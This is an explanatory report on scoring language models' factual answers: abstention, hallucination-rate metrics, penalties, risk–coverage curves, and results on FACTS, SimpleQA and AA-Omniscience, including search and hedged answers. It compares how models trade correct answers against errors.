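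A score of 0 ranks higher when the questions are harder. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. A model that answered no questions would still have scored 0, so it would have moved up the ranking.

### A hallucination rate that silence can win

The cautious policy has an Omniscience hallucination rate of 6 out of 46, or 13.0%. If the model attempts one of the 40 questions it had left blank and gets it wrong, the rate rises to 7 out of 46, or 15.2%. If it gets the question right, the rate still rises, to 6 out of 45, or 13.3%, because the denominator has one fewer blank and the number of errors hasn't changed.

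Filling in a blank can therefore never lower the rate, and any attempt that might be wrong raises it on average. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one does lower the rate, to 5 out of 45, or 11.1%, but replacing it with a blank lowers the rate slightly more, to 5 out of 46, or 10.9%. A model that answers nothing has a perfect rate of 0%.

Something close to this happened on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in September 2026. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported an Index of −1 for MiniCPM5-1B and explained that it declined most of the questions. If both figures come from the same version of the model and the test, then, allowing for rounding, the model with the lowest hallucination rate got at most about 1% of the questions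 right and at most about 1.5% wrong.

The larger MiniCPM5-2B is less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and scored −12 on the Index. That score means it got about 20% wrong, so its hallucination rate is 20/92, or 22%, which matches the published figure. Artificial Analysis attributes the model's score to abstaining. But only about 28% of its attempts were correct, and breaking even on the Index takes 50%, so by that standard it should have abstained more.

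### The same model under each metric

The next table scores the invented model under four policies. The one new policy skips 40 of the 100 questions at random, regardless of confidence, so its figures are averages.

| | Answers everything | Skips the unsure 40 | Skips 40 at random | Answers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 54 | 37.2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 38 | 6 | 22.8 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 54% | 37.2% | 0% |
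| F1 | 62% | 67.5% | 46.5% | 0% |
| Omniscience Index | 24 | 48 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Attempted accuracy | 62% | 90% | 62% | undefined |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 13.0% | 36.3% | 0% |

Answering everything gives the best accuracy and the worst hallucination rate, and answering nothing does the reverse. F1 and the Index are both higher when the model skips the 40 questions it is unsure about, but the two scores can rank these strategies differently. If the model had a 40% chance of answering each of those questions correctly instead of 20%, answering them rather than skipping them would raise F1 from 67.5% to 70% but lower the Index from 48 to 40.

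Skipping questions at random takes no skill, but it cuts the error rate from 38% to 22.8% and the hallucination rate from 100% to 36.3%. Attempted accuracy stays at 62%, so the remaining answers are no more reliable. If a developer reports only that a model's hallucination rate has fallen, the model may just be skipping more questions at random.

### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve separates how much a system answers from how well it chooses what to answer. To draw one, an evaluator has the system answer every question and records its confidence each time. The evaluator then grades the answers, sorts them from most to least confident, and goes down the list, calculating the share of answers so far that are wrong.

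| Confidence | Answer | Attempt rate with the cutoff here | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | right | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | right | 80% | 25% |
| 30% | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the curve. It can dip, as it does here between 60% and 80%, though it is usually smoother with thousands of questions. The curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would be identical if the system had reported half as much confidence in every answer. However, a cutoff of 0.75 gives the intended result only if the confidence is calibrated.

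The area under the curve summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. It is roughly the average of the last column, which is 20% here. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret it as the error share expected if the attempt rate were picked at random. With the same five answers, a perfect ordering would put both wrong ones at the bottom and give an average of 13%, while a random ordering would give 40%. The area can mislead when two curves cross, because the system with the smaller area may be worse at the attempt rate somebody needs.

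For the invented model, the curve is flat at 10% until the attempt rate reaches 60%, then rises to 27.5% at an attempt rate of 80% and 38% at 100%. The area under it is about 17%, compared with 38% if the model skipped questions at random.

Raising the cutoff gives diminishing returns. Skipping 100 questions on which a model has a 20% chance of being right removes 80 errors, but skipping 100 on which it has a 90% chance removes only 10. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's general result that, on a graph of the error rate against the share of questions rejected, the slope at any point equals the chance of error at which the system starts to reject. A system with a confidence cutoff of t therefore removes about 1 − t errors for each further question it skips.

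### Moving along a curve and getting a better one

A benchmark usually publishes one attempt rate and one attempted accuracy for each model, which give a single point on that model's curve of accuracy against attempt rate. On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted nearly every question and gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted about half, and their results could lie on the same curve. If o4-mini had skipped half of the questions and chosen them well enough, it might have matched the newer model's results without knowing anything more. Or its confidence might be too poor a guide to correctness for any cutoff to produce those results. We can't tell which is true from two points, and the developer would have to publish confidence scores.

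Changing the cutoff moves a model along its curve, trading correct answers against errors. A better curve allows fewer errors at the same attempt rate. A model can reach one by learning more facts or by getting better at identifying which of its answers are right. If the invented model learned enough about 10 of its 40 hard questions to have a 90% chance on each, it could answer 70 questions, with 63 right and 7 wrong. That is one more correct answer and 31 fewer errors than it previously got by answering everything. If it could instead pick out 5 of the 8 hard questions it would guess correctly, it could answer 65 questions, with 59 right and still 6 wrong.

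Terven and colleagues achieved an improvement of the second kind. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, then compared two ways of choosing which of those answers to show. In the simpler method, they asked the model whether each answer was true and converted its preference for "True" over "False" into a calibrated probability. The other method used a selector, a version of the same model that they had trained on 8,000 of its earlier answers to recognize which were right. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised the attempt rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of shown answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 errors either way.

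The gain didn't carry over well to another set of questions, NQ-Open. There the selector still beat the simpler method, but it scored worse than a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues give an identity that explains how this can happen. In their units,

average score = attempt rate × (attempted accuracy − t)

so a system loses points whenever its attempted accuracy is below the threshold, and loses more of them the more it answers. They had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and its confidence may have been too high for the new questions.

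### Comparing systems at equal attempt rates

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give an example of why comparing models on a single score doesn't work. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first has the lower error rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against about 5%). Neither measure shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, since the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

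Some argue that systems should be compared at the same attempt rate. A model trained to abstain usually has one fixed attempt rate, but a system with an adjustable cutoff can match it. Suppose a rival to the invented model attempts 80 of the 100 questions and gets 60 right and 20 wrong. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 75%, which looks much worse than the cautious policy's 90%. But if the invented model also attempted 80 questions, it would get 58 right and 22 wrong on average. The rival is slightly better at that attempt rate, though it might still be worse at a 60% attempt rate.

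Matching the attempt rates also makes it possible to say where an advantage comes from. With the attempt rate held at a, Zhang and colleagues split the share of wrong answers into

risk = r₀/a − G_ans − ((1 − a)/a) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the share of wrong answers when the original model answers everything. G_ans measures how much the answers improved. It is the number of answers that changed from wrong to right minus the number that changed from right to wrong, all divided by the number attempted. G_dis measures how well the model chooses which questions to skip. It is the share of skipped questions that the original model would have got wrong.

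For the cautious policy, r₀ is 38%, a is 60% and G_ans is zero, because the answers haven't changed. Of the 40 skipped questions, 32 would have been wrong, so G_dis is 80% and the risk is 10%. Skipping 40 questions at random would give a G_dis of 38% and leave the risk at 38%. If a model's answers became more accurate but it chose which questions to skip no better than chance, its risk would also fall, and the formula would count the whole improvement under G_ans.

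### Choosing the penalty

The right L for a particular use is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one, both measured relative to getting no answer.

For someone trying to remember the title of a film, the right title might save ten minutes of searching, and a wrong one might waste a minute before the person realizes it's the wrong film. L is then 0.1 and the threshold is 9%. For a nurse checking the maximum dose of a drug, a correct answer saves a quick look in the hospital's reference guide, while a wrong one could injure a patient. If the hospital would rather do 1,000 unnecessary lookups than act on one wrong dose, L is 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%.

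No single policy suits both of them. If the 100 questions were about films, the invented model would score 58.2 by answering everything and 53.4 by skipping the 40 it is unsure about. If they were about doses, it should answer none of them, because even its 90% chance of being right on the easier questions is far too low. With a compromise threshold of 50%, the model would withhold some useful film titles and still give the nurse some wrong doses.

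What the user can fall back on without an answer matters as much as the harm from a wrong one. A medic with no reference guide and no time gains much more from a correct answer than the nurse does, so L is lower even though a wrong dose is just as dangerous. L is also lower when the user can easily check the answer. A model often can't distinguish these situations.

L is hard to set in practice. Franc and colleagues note that the losses from an error and from a rejection may be measured in different units, such as injuries and minutes. They show that someone who can't choose a value for L can instead set a maximum share of answers that are wrong or a minimum attempt rate. The best policy for each target is still a confidence cutoff, sometimes with random choices among the questions exactly at the cutoff. For example, if at most 20% of the invented model's answers may be wrong, it should answer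 the 60 easier questions and any 10 of the 40 unsure ones, which gives 14 expected errors in 70 answers.

Benchmark designers face the same difficulty, since they don't know who will use the models. Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary". With their example penalty of 9, a model must correctly answer at least 90% of the questions it attempts to avoid a negative score, and none of the models they tested in 2024 did. Kalai and colleagues argue that when a test doesn't state its threshold, no model can be best for every threshold unless it is always right. Stating the threshold in the prompt would in principle let one model serve both the film fan and the nurse, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which models abstained about equally often whatever penalty the prompt gave.

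## What models do on short factual questions

If telling a model that wrong answers are penalized barely changes how often it abstains, users mostly get its default behavior. Published results from FACTS, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience show these defaults reasonably well. We can also use the results to compare any two models by calculating how many errors the more cautious one avoids for each correct answer it gives up.

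### Answering from memory

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions, which models must answer without searching the web. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that interested many users, chose the less common topics, and kept only facts that appear in Wikipedia, since models have very likely seen it in training. One question is who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Another is what the boiling point of triphosgene is in Celsius, and any answer from 203 to 206 counts as correct.

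They then filtered the questions to make the test harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed an answer to each question using web search, and five open-weight models tried the same questions without searching. Only questions that all five got wrong stayed in the set, and three people checked each of those. Because of this filter, models do worse here than they would on everyday questions. It probably also makes guessing look worse than usual, since it removed many questions on which a half-remembered answer would have been right.

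The table shows ten of the 15 models. The error rate is 100% minus the accuracy and hedging rates. It may be a few tenths of a point too high, because the grader could also mark an answer "unknown" when it couldn't tell whether the answer matched the reference.

| Model | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Hedging rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
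| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 64.5% | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 63.6% | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 47.4% | 29.9% | 36.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 35.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 32.3% | 5.1% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 22.9% | 10.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% | 16.4% |

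Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers and graded the test, which might help the Gemini models a little. But people verified the answers, and a mixed panel of Gemini, OpenAI and Grok graders ranked the models in the same order.

### GPT-5 against o3

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the older o3. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted about 11 more than GPT-5 and got 1.3 more right and 10.1 more wrong. Choosing GPT-5 over o3 therefore avoids nearly 8 errors for each correct answer lost, about twice the ratio in the invented example.

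To find the penalty at which the two models are equally good, we can set their scores equal:

57.0 − 41.1L = 55.7 − 31.0L

L = 1.3 / 10.1 ≈ 0.13

The matching threshold is 11%, the same as the share of o3's extra attempts that were correct (1.3 out of 11.4). For the person trying to remember a film title, with a penalty of 0.1, o3 and GPT-5 are almost tied, at 52.9 and 52.6. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 leads 24.7 to 15.9.

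The figure of 0.13 is imprecise because each accuracy score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the true gap could be roughly 3 points larger or smaller than 1.3. If o3 were 4.3 points more accurate, the break-even penalty would be 0.6. If GPT-5 were at least as accurate as o3, it would be the better choice at any penalty. Other tests point toward the second possibility. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered 40.7% of questions correctly and o3 38.4%. Their figures imply that GPT-5 answered 48.7% incorrectly and o3 53.7%.

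Choosing a model is also different from choosing how often a model should abstain. If o3 had skipped another 11.4 questions at random, it would have lost 6.6 correct answers, but GPT-5 gave only 1.3 fewer than o3. Perhaps GPT-5 can answer about as many questions correctly as o3 and mostly skips ones it would get wrong. Or perhaps it can answer more questions correctly than o3 but loses some of those answers by abstaining.

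We can't tell which, because nobody made GPT-5 answer the 13.3% of questions it left blank. If 10% of those guesses would have been right, then for every 100 questions GPT-5 lost 1.3 correct answers by abstaining and avoided 12 errors. If 30% would have been right, it lost 4 correct answers and avoided 9.3 errors, so abstaining was worthwhile only if the penalty per error was above 0.43. This uncertainty matters to a developer deciding whether GPT-5 should guess more, but not to a user choosing between the two models.

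### Cases that don't fit a simple tradeoff

Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, yet it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 (22.2% against 31.0%). It also gave more right answers, so it would score higher than GPT-5 under any penalty for wrong answers. Its error rate was lower because it could answer more of the questions correctly, which left fewer to guess on. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time, about as often as o3 (96%) and much more often than GPT-5 (70%).

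GPT-5 mini had the lowest error rate of all 15 models, 16.4%, by leaving two-thirds of the questions blank. On these questions, it would outscore the full GPT-5 only if the penalty for a wrong answer were above 2.7. At penalties that high, a model that answered nothing would outscore both, because GPT-5 mini's score turns negative at a penalty of about 1 and GPT-5's at 1.8.

GPT-5 mini looks much better next to o4-mini, an earlier small model from OpenAI. It got 4.4 points fewer right and 52.7 points fewer wrong, for a break-even penalty of 0.08. The tradeoff was even more favorable in the SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues published, apparently for the same two models. The newer model's accuracy was 2 points lower and its error rate 49 points lower, for a break-even penalty of 0.04. Skipping half the questions at random would have cut o4-mini's accuracy from 24% to about 12%, well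 below the newer model's 22%. But the newer model was right on just 46% of its attempts, so with a penalty of 1 it would score −4, slightly below the 0 it would get for answering nothing.

The two Claude Opus models are harder to interpret. Claude 4.5 Opus abstained half as often as its predecessor, Claude 4.1 Opus. It attempted about 16 more questions per 100 and got 2.7 fewer right, so its error rate rose by 18.6 points. If the newer model knew as much as the old one and was only more willing to guess, we would expect it to get at least a few more questions right. There is no sign of such a gain, though the drop in accuracy is about the size of the margin of error and could be chance.

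On AA-Omniscience, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more questions correctly than the older Claude 4.1 Opus. Jackson and colleagues gave Claude 4.1 Opus an accuracy of 36% and an Index of 4.8, which implies that it got 31% of questions wrong. Their leaderboard later listed Opus 4.5 at 45.7% right and 32% wrong with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), and 40.7% right and 45% wrong without it. Cheng and colleagues label one of their Claude models "Thinking" but not Opus 4.5, so they may have tested it without reasoning. That could explain the high error rate they found, though not the low accuracy.

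### With web search

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory, often because they combine several facts. In one, the model must name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). Cheng and colleagues removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and gave every model the same search engine, Brave.

| Model | Hedging rate, memory | Hedging rate, search | Error rate, memory | Error rate, search |
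|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4% | 4.4% | 22.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9% | 12.6% | 34.9% | 23.5% |
| o3 | 1.9% | 7.3% | 41.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 9.1% | 31.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 14.0% | 16.9% | 55.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 29.9% | 26.9% | 36.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.6% | 22.5% | 16.4% | 9.6% |

All 15 models made fewer errors on the search test than on the memory test. Their hedging rates also moved closer together, ranging from 1% to 68% on the memory test and from 4% to 27% on the search test. Seven models abstained more with search, including all three Gemini models, and eight abstained less. GPT-5 mini abstained less, which makes sense because it could look things up. It's less clear why Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained more, but a search that turns up nothing may be a clearer warning than a vague memory.

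These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of search, because the two tests have different questions and no model took the search test without the search engine. The only direct comparison covers an early version of one group of questions, on which the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. That 8-point gain is much smaller than the improvement most of the 15 models show between the two tests.

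Abstaining loses more correct answers when a model can look them up, because more of its attempts would succeed. With search, Claude 4.5 Opus got 73.2% right and GPT-5 got 77.7%. Claude gave up 4.5 points of accuracy to avoid 3.3 points of error, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is at least 1.4 times the credit for a correct answer. Against Gemini 3 Pro, which got 83.8% right, it gave up 10.6 points to avoid 1.9, so the penalty would have to be at least 5.6 times the credit. On the memory questions, by contrast, GPT-5 mini lost few correct answers by abstaining, because few of o4-mini's extra guesses were right.

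Search also removes o3's one apparent advantage. With search, GPT-5's share of correct answers was 2.9 points higher than o3's and its share of wrong answers was 4.7 points lower, while it abstained slightly more often.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

Every question in FACTS Search has an answer, but users also ask questions that have none, and searching can do harm in those cases. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines "over-searching" as searching that doesn't improve the response, either because the model already knows the answer or because nobody does.

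One test set has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones are about the future (who won the 2030 World Cup), some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and others leave out something essential (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). Each kind comes with similar questions that do have answers, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. Nine models answered the whole set twice, once from memory and once with a Wikipedia search tool.

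Search raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of responses that correctly abstained fell from about 54% to 48%. Xie and colleagues report these as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, which are relative changes and are larger than the differences in percentage points.

More than half of the decline in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only 2.5 points on average, and one, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Search was still worthwhile overall. With correct answers and correct abstentions weighted equally, it would lower the average score only if more than about two-thirds of the questions were unanswerable.

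The effect is clearer when a single model is allowed more searches. Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and stopped improving after about seven, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response and lowered abstention by 1.2 points, or about seven questions, which is too small a change to conclude much from.

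Models abstained more when the retrieved text contained evidence that the question had no answer. This may partly explain why search hurts, since an encyclopedia has plenty of text about past World Cups but little about the 2030 winner being unknown. A model that finds many relevant pages may treat them as support for answering.

The questions with missing context leave out details that search can't supply, such as which Georgia the user meant. Models abstained on only 28% of these questions without search and 22% with it, which suggests that search is only a small part of the problem.

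### AA-Omniscience since November 2025

FACTS and SimpleQA give one set of results for each model. AA-Omniscience has run for a year, so its results show how successive models from the same company differ.

At launch, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. One question is what type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on `super.prop`. Models can't search, and they are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Even so, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of the first 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

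The error rate is the Omniscience hallucination rate multiplied by the share of responses that were not correct. For example, Gemini 3 Pro got 55.9% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 90.9% of the rest, so its error rate was 90.9% × 44.1%, or 40.1%. Where the published text omits one of the figures, we work it out from the Index and mark the value "about".

| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate |
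|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original 6,000 questions* | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | March 2026 | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | about 86% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | about 73% | about 24% |
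| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| *Revised 3,000 questions* | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 2026 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | December 2026 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

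The words in parentheses are reasoning settings. Higher settings let a model reason for longer before it answers.

The largest change between consecutive models is from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Jackson and colleagues' figures, the newer model got 39 fewer questions right out of 6,000 and 1,067 fewer wrong. It avoided 27 errors for each correct answer lost, which gives a break-even penalty of about 0.04. The hallucination rate fell by 41 points, but the share of all questions answered wrong fell by 18 points.

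The next step gave up more correct answers for each error avoided. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy was 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's and its error rate about 15 points lower, so Argon scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above roughly 0.35 of the credit for a correct one. We would expect this pattern if Google had kept raising the confidence cutoff on a single model, because the guesses least likely to be right would be dropped first. But these are different models, and Argon could also have learned some facts and lost others.

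Argon and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same Index scores, 42 and 43, even though Astra's rate of correct answers was 13 points higher and its rate of wrong answers was about 11 or 12 points higher. Astra is the better choice for someone who wants a possible answer to test, while Argon is probably better for someone who would act on the answer without checking it.

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard in April, but its Index was 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered about 2 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini did, and 15 points more incorrectly.

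### The revised questions

The two halves of the table aren't comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the easiest questions and those already public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions in the new version, all private.

Most models scored lower on the new set, but Argon's Index rose from 42 to 46 as its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions in the old set might explain the difference. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that knows the right answer will give it and lose a point. Such questions could cause a large share of a very cautious model's errors, because it makes few others, and a smaller share of the errors of a model that guesses. This explanation is a guess, since the individual answers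 aren't available.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon's accuracy on the new questions was 10 points higher than Argon's and its error rate about 2.5 points higher. Carbon is therefore the better choice unless an error does more than about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

The newest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has Claude Fable 5.2 far ahead on accuracy, at 79%, and the two Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rates. Which is best depends on the penalty:

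- At L = 1, Fable 5.2 scores 67, Carbon 54 and Argon 46.
- At L = 3, the three are within about 3 points of each other.
- At L = 9, Argon scores about 29 and Carbon about 17, while Fable 5.2 falls to about −29.

For the nurse checking a maximum dose, with a penalty of 1,000, all three models are far worse than no answer. The scores reflect each model's default policy under one prompt, and a different confidence cutoff could change the ranking. For example, Fable 5.2 might do better at L = 9 if it abstained whenever its confidence was below 90%.

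The results also make it hard to describe a company's models as permanently cautious or bold. The three Gemini models in FACTS Parametric abstained on at most 5% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest hallucination rates of any leading model on AA-Omniscience. Less than a year later, Gemini models had the lowest rates. The hallucination rates of OpenAI's models rose from 51% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-5.2 and about 86% for GPT-5.5, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Even if "recall-oriented" fit the Gemini models of 2025, it is a poor description of how Gemini 4 answers short questions.

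### One model at two settings

These comparisons don't isolate a model's willingness to answer, because models also differ in size, training data and post-training, all of which can change what a model knows as well as when it abstains. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate but not always more reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, got only 16% of the questions right, but it got about 22% wrong, less than half of GPT-5's error rate.

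Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings avoids some of these problems. Jackson and colleagues did this for several models, and the error rates below are calculated from their March 2026 figures.

| Model | Settings compared | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | none → high | 29.1% → 37.6% | 64.0% → 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | none → on | 40.7% → 45.7% | 44.7% → 32.5% |
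| Gemini 3 Pro | low → high | 47.1% → 55.9% | 44.9% → 40.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | medium → xhigh | 37.7% → 43.8% | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | medium → high | 22.2% → 24.0% | 33.0% → 41.1% |

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they reasoned more. GPT-5.1's error rate halved, and its accuracy rose by 8.5 points. A model can therefore improve on both measures without further training.

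At their higher settings, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini did give both more right answers and more wrong ones. For GPT-5 mini, right answers rose by 1.8 points and wrong answers by 8.2, which is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.2. The tradeoff was better for GPT-5.2, with 6.1 points more right and 7.1 more wrong. Longer reasoning may help a model recall a fact, or it may make the model more likely to guess, and these totals don't show which.

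Gemini 4 Carbon may belong with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Its hallucination rate is 11% with high reasoning and 4% with medium. Artificial Analysis doesn't state its accuracy with medium reasoning, so it isn't clear how many correct answers it loses by being more cautious.

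## Hedged, partial and less specific answers

Most of the scores discussed so far classify each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. A model that has high confidence in only part of an answer has other options, such as giving only that part.

### One question, five replies

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so all three answers had the wrong day and month but the right year.

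A model in this position could reply in at least five ways. The table shows how they would do on SimpleQA, on AA-Omniscience and on a scale from Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. Their scale gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for no answer, and more points for a correct answer the more it narrows down the date. A correct answer that spans w years scores

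ln(1000/w) / ln(1000 × 365)

which is 1 for the exact day, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century.

| Reply | SimpleQA | Omniscience Index | Ellinger and Groh |
|---|---|---|---|
| "March 22, 1958" | incorrect | −1 | −1 |
| "I think it was March 22, 1958" | incorrect | −1 | −1 |
| "In the 1950s" | probably not attempted | probably 0 | 0.36 |
| "March 22, May 19 or December 1, 1958" | incorrect | probably −1 | not scored |
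| "I don't know" | not attempted | 0 | 0 |

On SimpleQA, the list fails for the same reason as the reply that named both Weghorst and van Dijk. The decade is true but lacks the date, so Omniscience would probably mark it partly correct. The short questions in FACTS are presumably graded much like those in SimpleQA. Many older tests are stricter because they compare a reply with reference answers at a single level of detail, so they would mark even "1958" wrong.

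These marks are a poor measure of how useful the replies are. If someone wants to know roughly how old Bils is, the decade helps somewhat and even the wrong date is close enough, but "I don't know" doesn't help. Someone filling in a form needs the exact date, so the unhedged wrong date is the worst reply for them, since "I think" at least suggests checking. The list is useful to someone who can check its three dates against a record, but it would be misleading if it didn't include the right one.

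A reply can also abstain and still give an answer, as in "I don't know, but my best guess is March 22, 1958." One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) requests this format. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, used a judge model to label separately whether a reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer. When they altered the internal activations of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, to make it abstain, 28% of its replies abstained without answering (full abstention) and 60% abstained but still attempted an answer (partial abstention).

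*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) puts abstaining and hedging in one framework by treating a reply as a set of possible answers. For Bils, the exact date leaves one possible day, the list leaves three, the decade leaves 3,652 and "I don't know" leaves every day. The model then has to select how large a set to give, and abstaining gives the largest set.

### Answering less precisely

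To give credit for vaguer answers, a test needs reference answers at several levels of detail. Yona and colleagues took an existing set of questions, looked up short descriptions of the answers in Wikidata, and had a language model write coarser versions. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the list goes from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. Their test, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. It also gets an informativeness score of

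e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is its position on the list and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ at 0.5, the town would earn 1, the county 0.61 and the country 0.37.

They also introduced DRAG, a method that chooses the level of detail by checking where a model's answers agree. It samples several answers to the same question, then uses a language model to state what they have in common, or to answer "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For example, it reduces the three dates for Bils to "1958".

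With ordinary decoding, PaLM 2-M, an older Google model, got 50% of the questions wrong. DRAG and prompts that allowed "I don't know" each reduced this to between 35% and 37%, but the model abstained on about 20% of the questions with such a prompt and on only 7% with DRAG. DRAG also raised the share of coarse but correct answers from 5% to 20%. By subtraction, the model gave correct and fully specific answers to between 36% and 40% of the questions with either approach, compared with about 45% under ordinary decoding. DRAG therefore did better mainly because the model gave vague but correct answers where it would have abstained with the prompt.

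Some of the vague answers may be lucky guesses. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

DRAG needs several samples for every question. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four open models to give a suitable level of detail in a single answer. For each question about when or where a well-known person was born or died, they sampled 20 answers and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. They trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if the answers disagreed too much. This training rewards agreement rather than truth, so a model can learn to repeat a consistent mistake.

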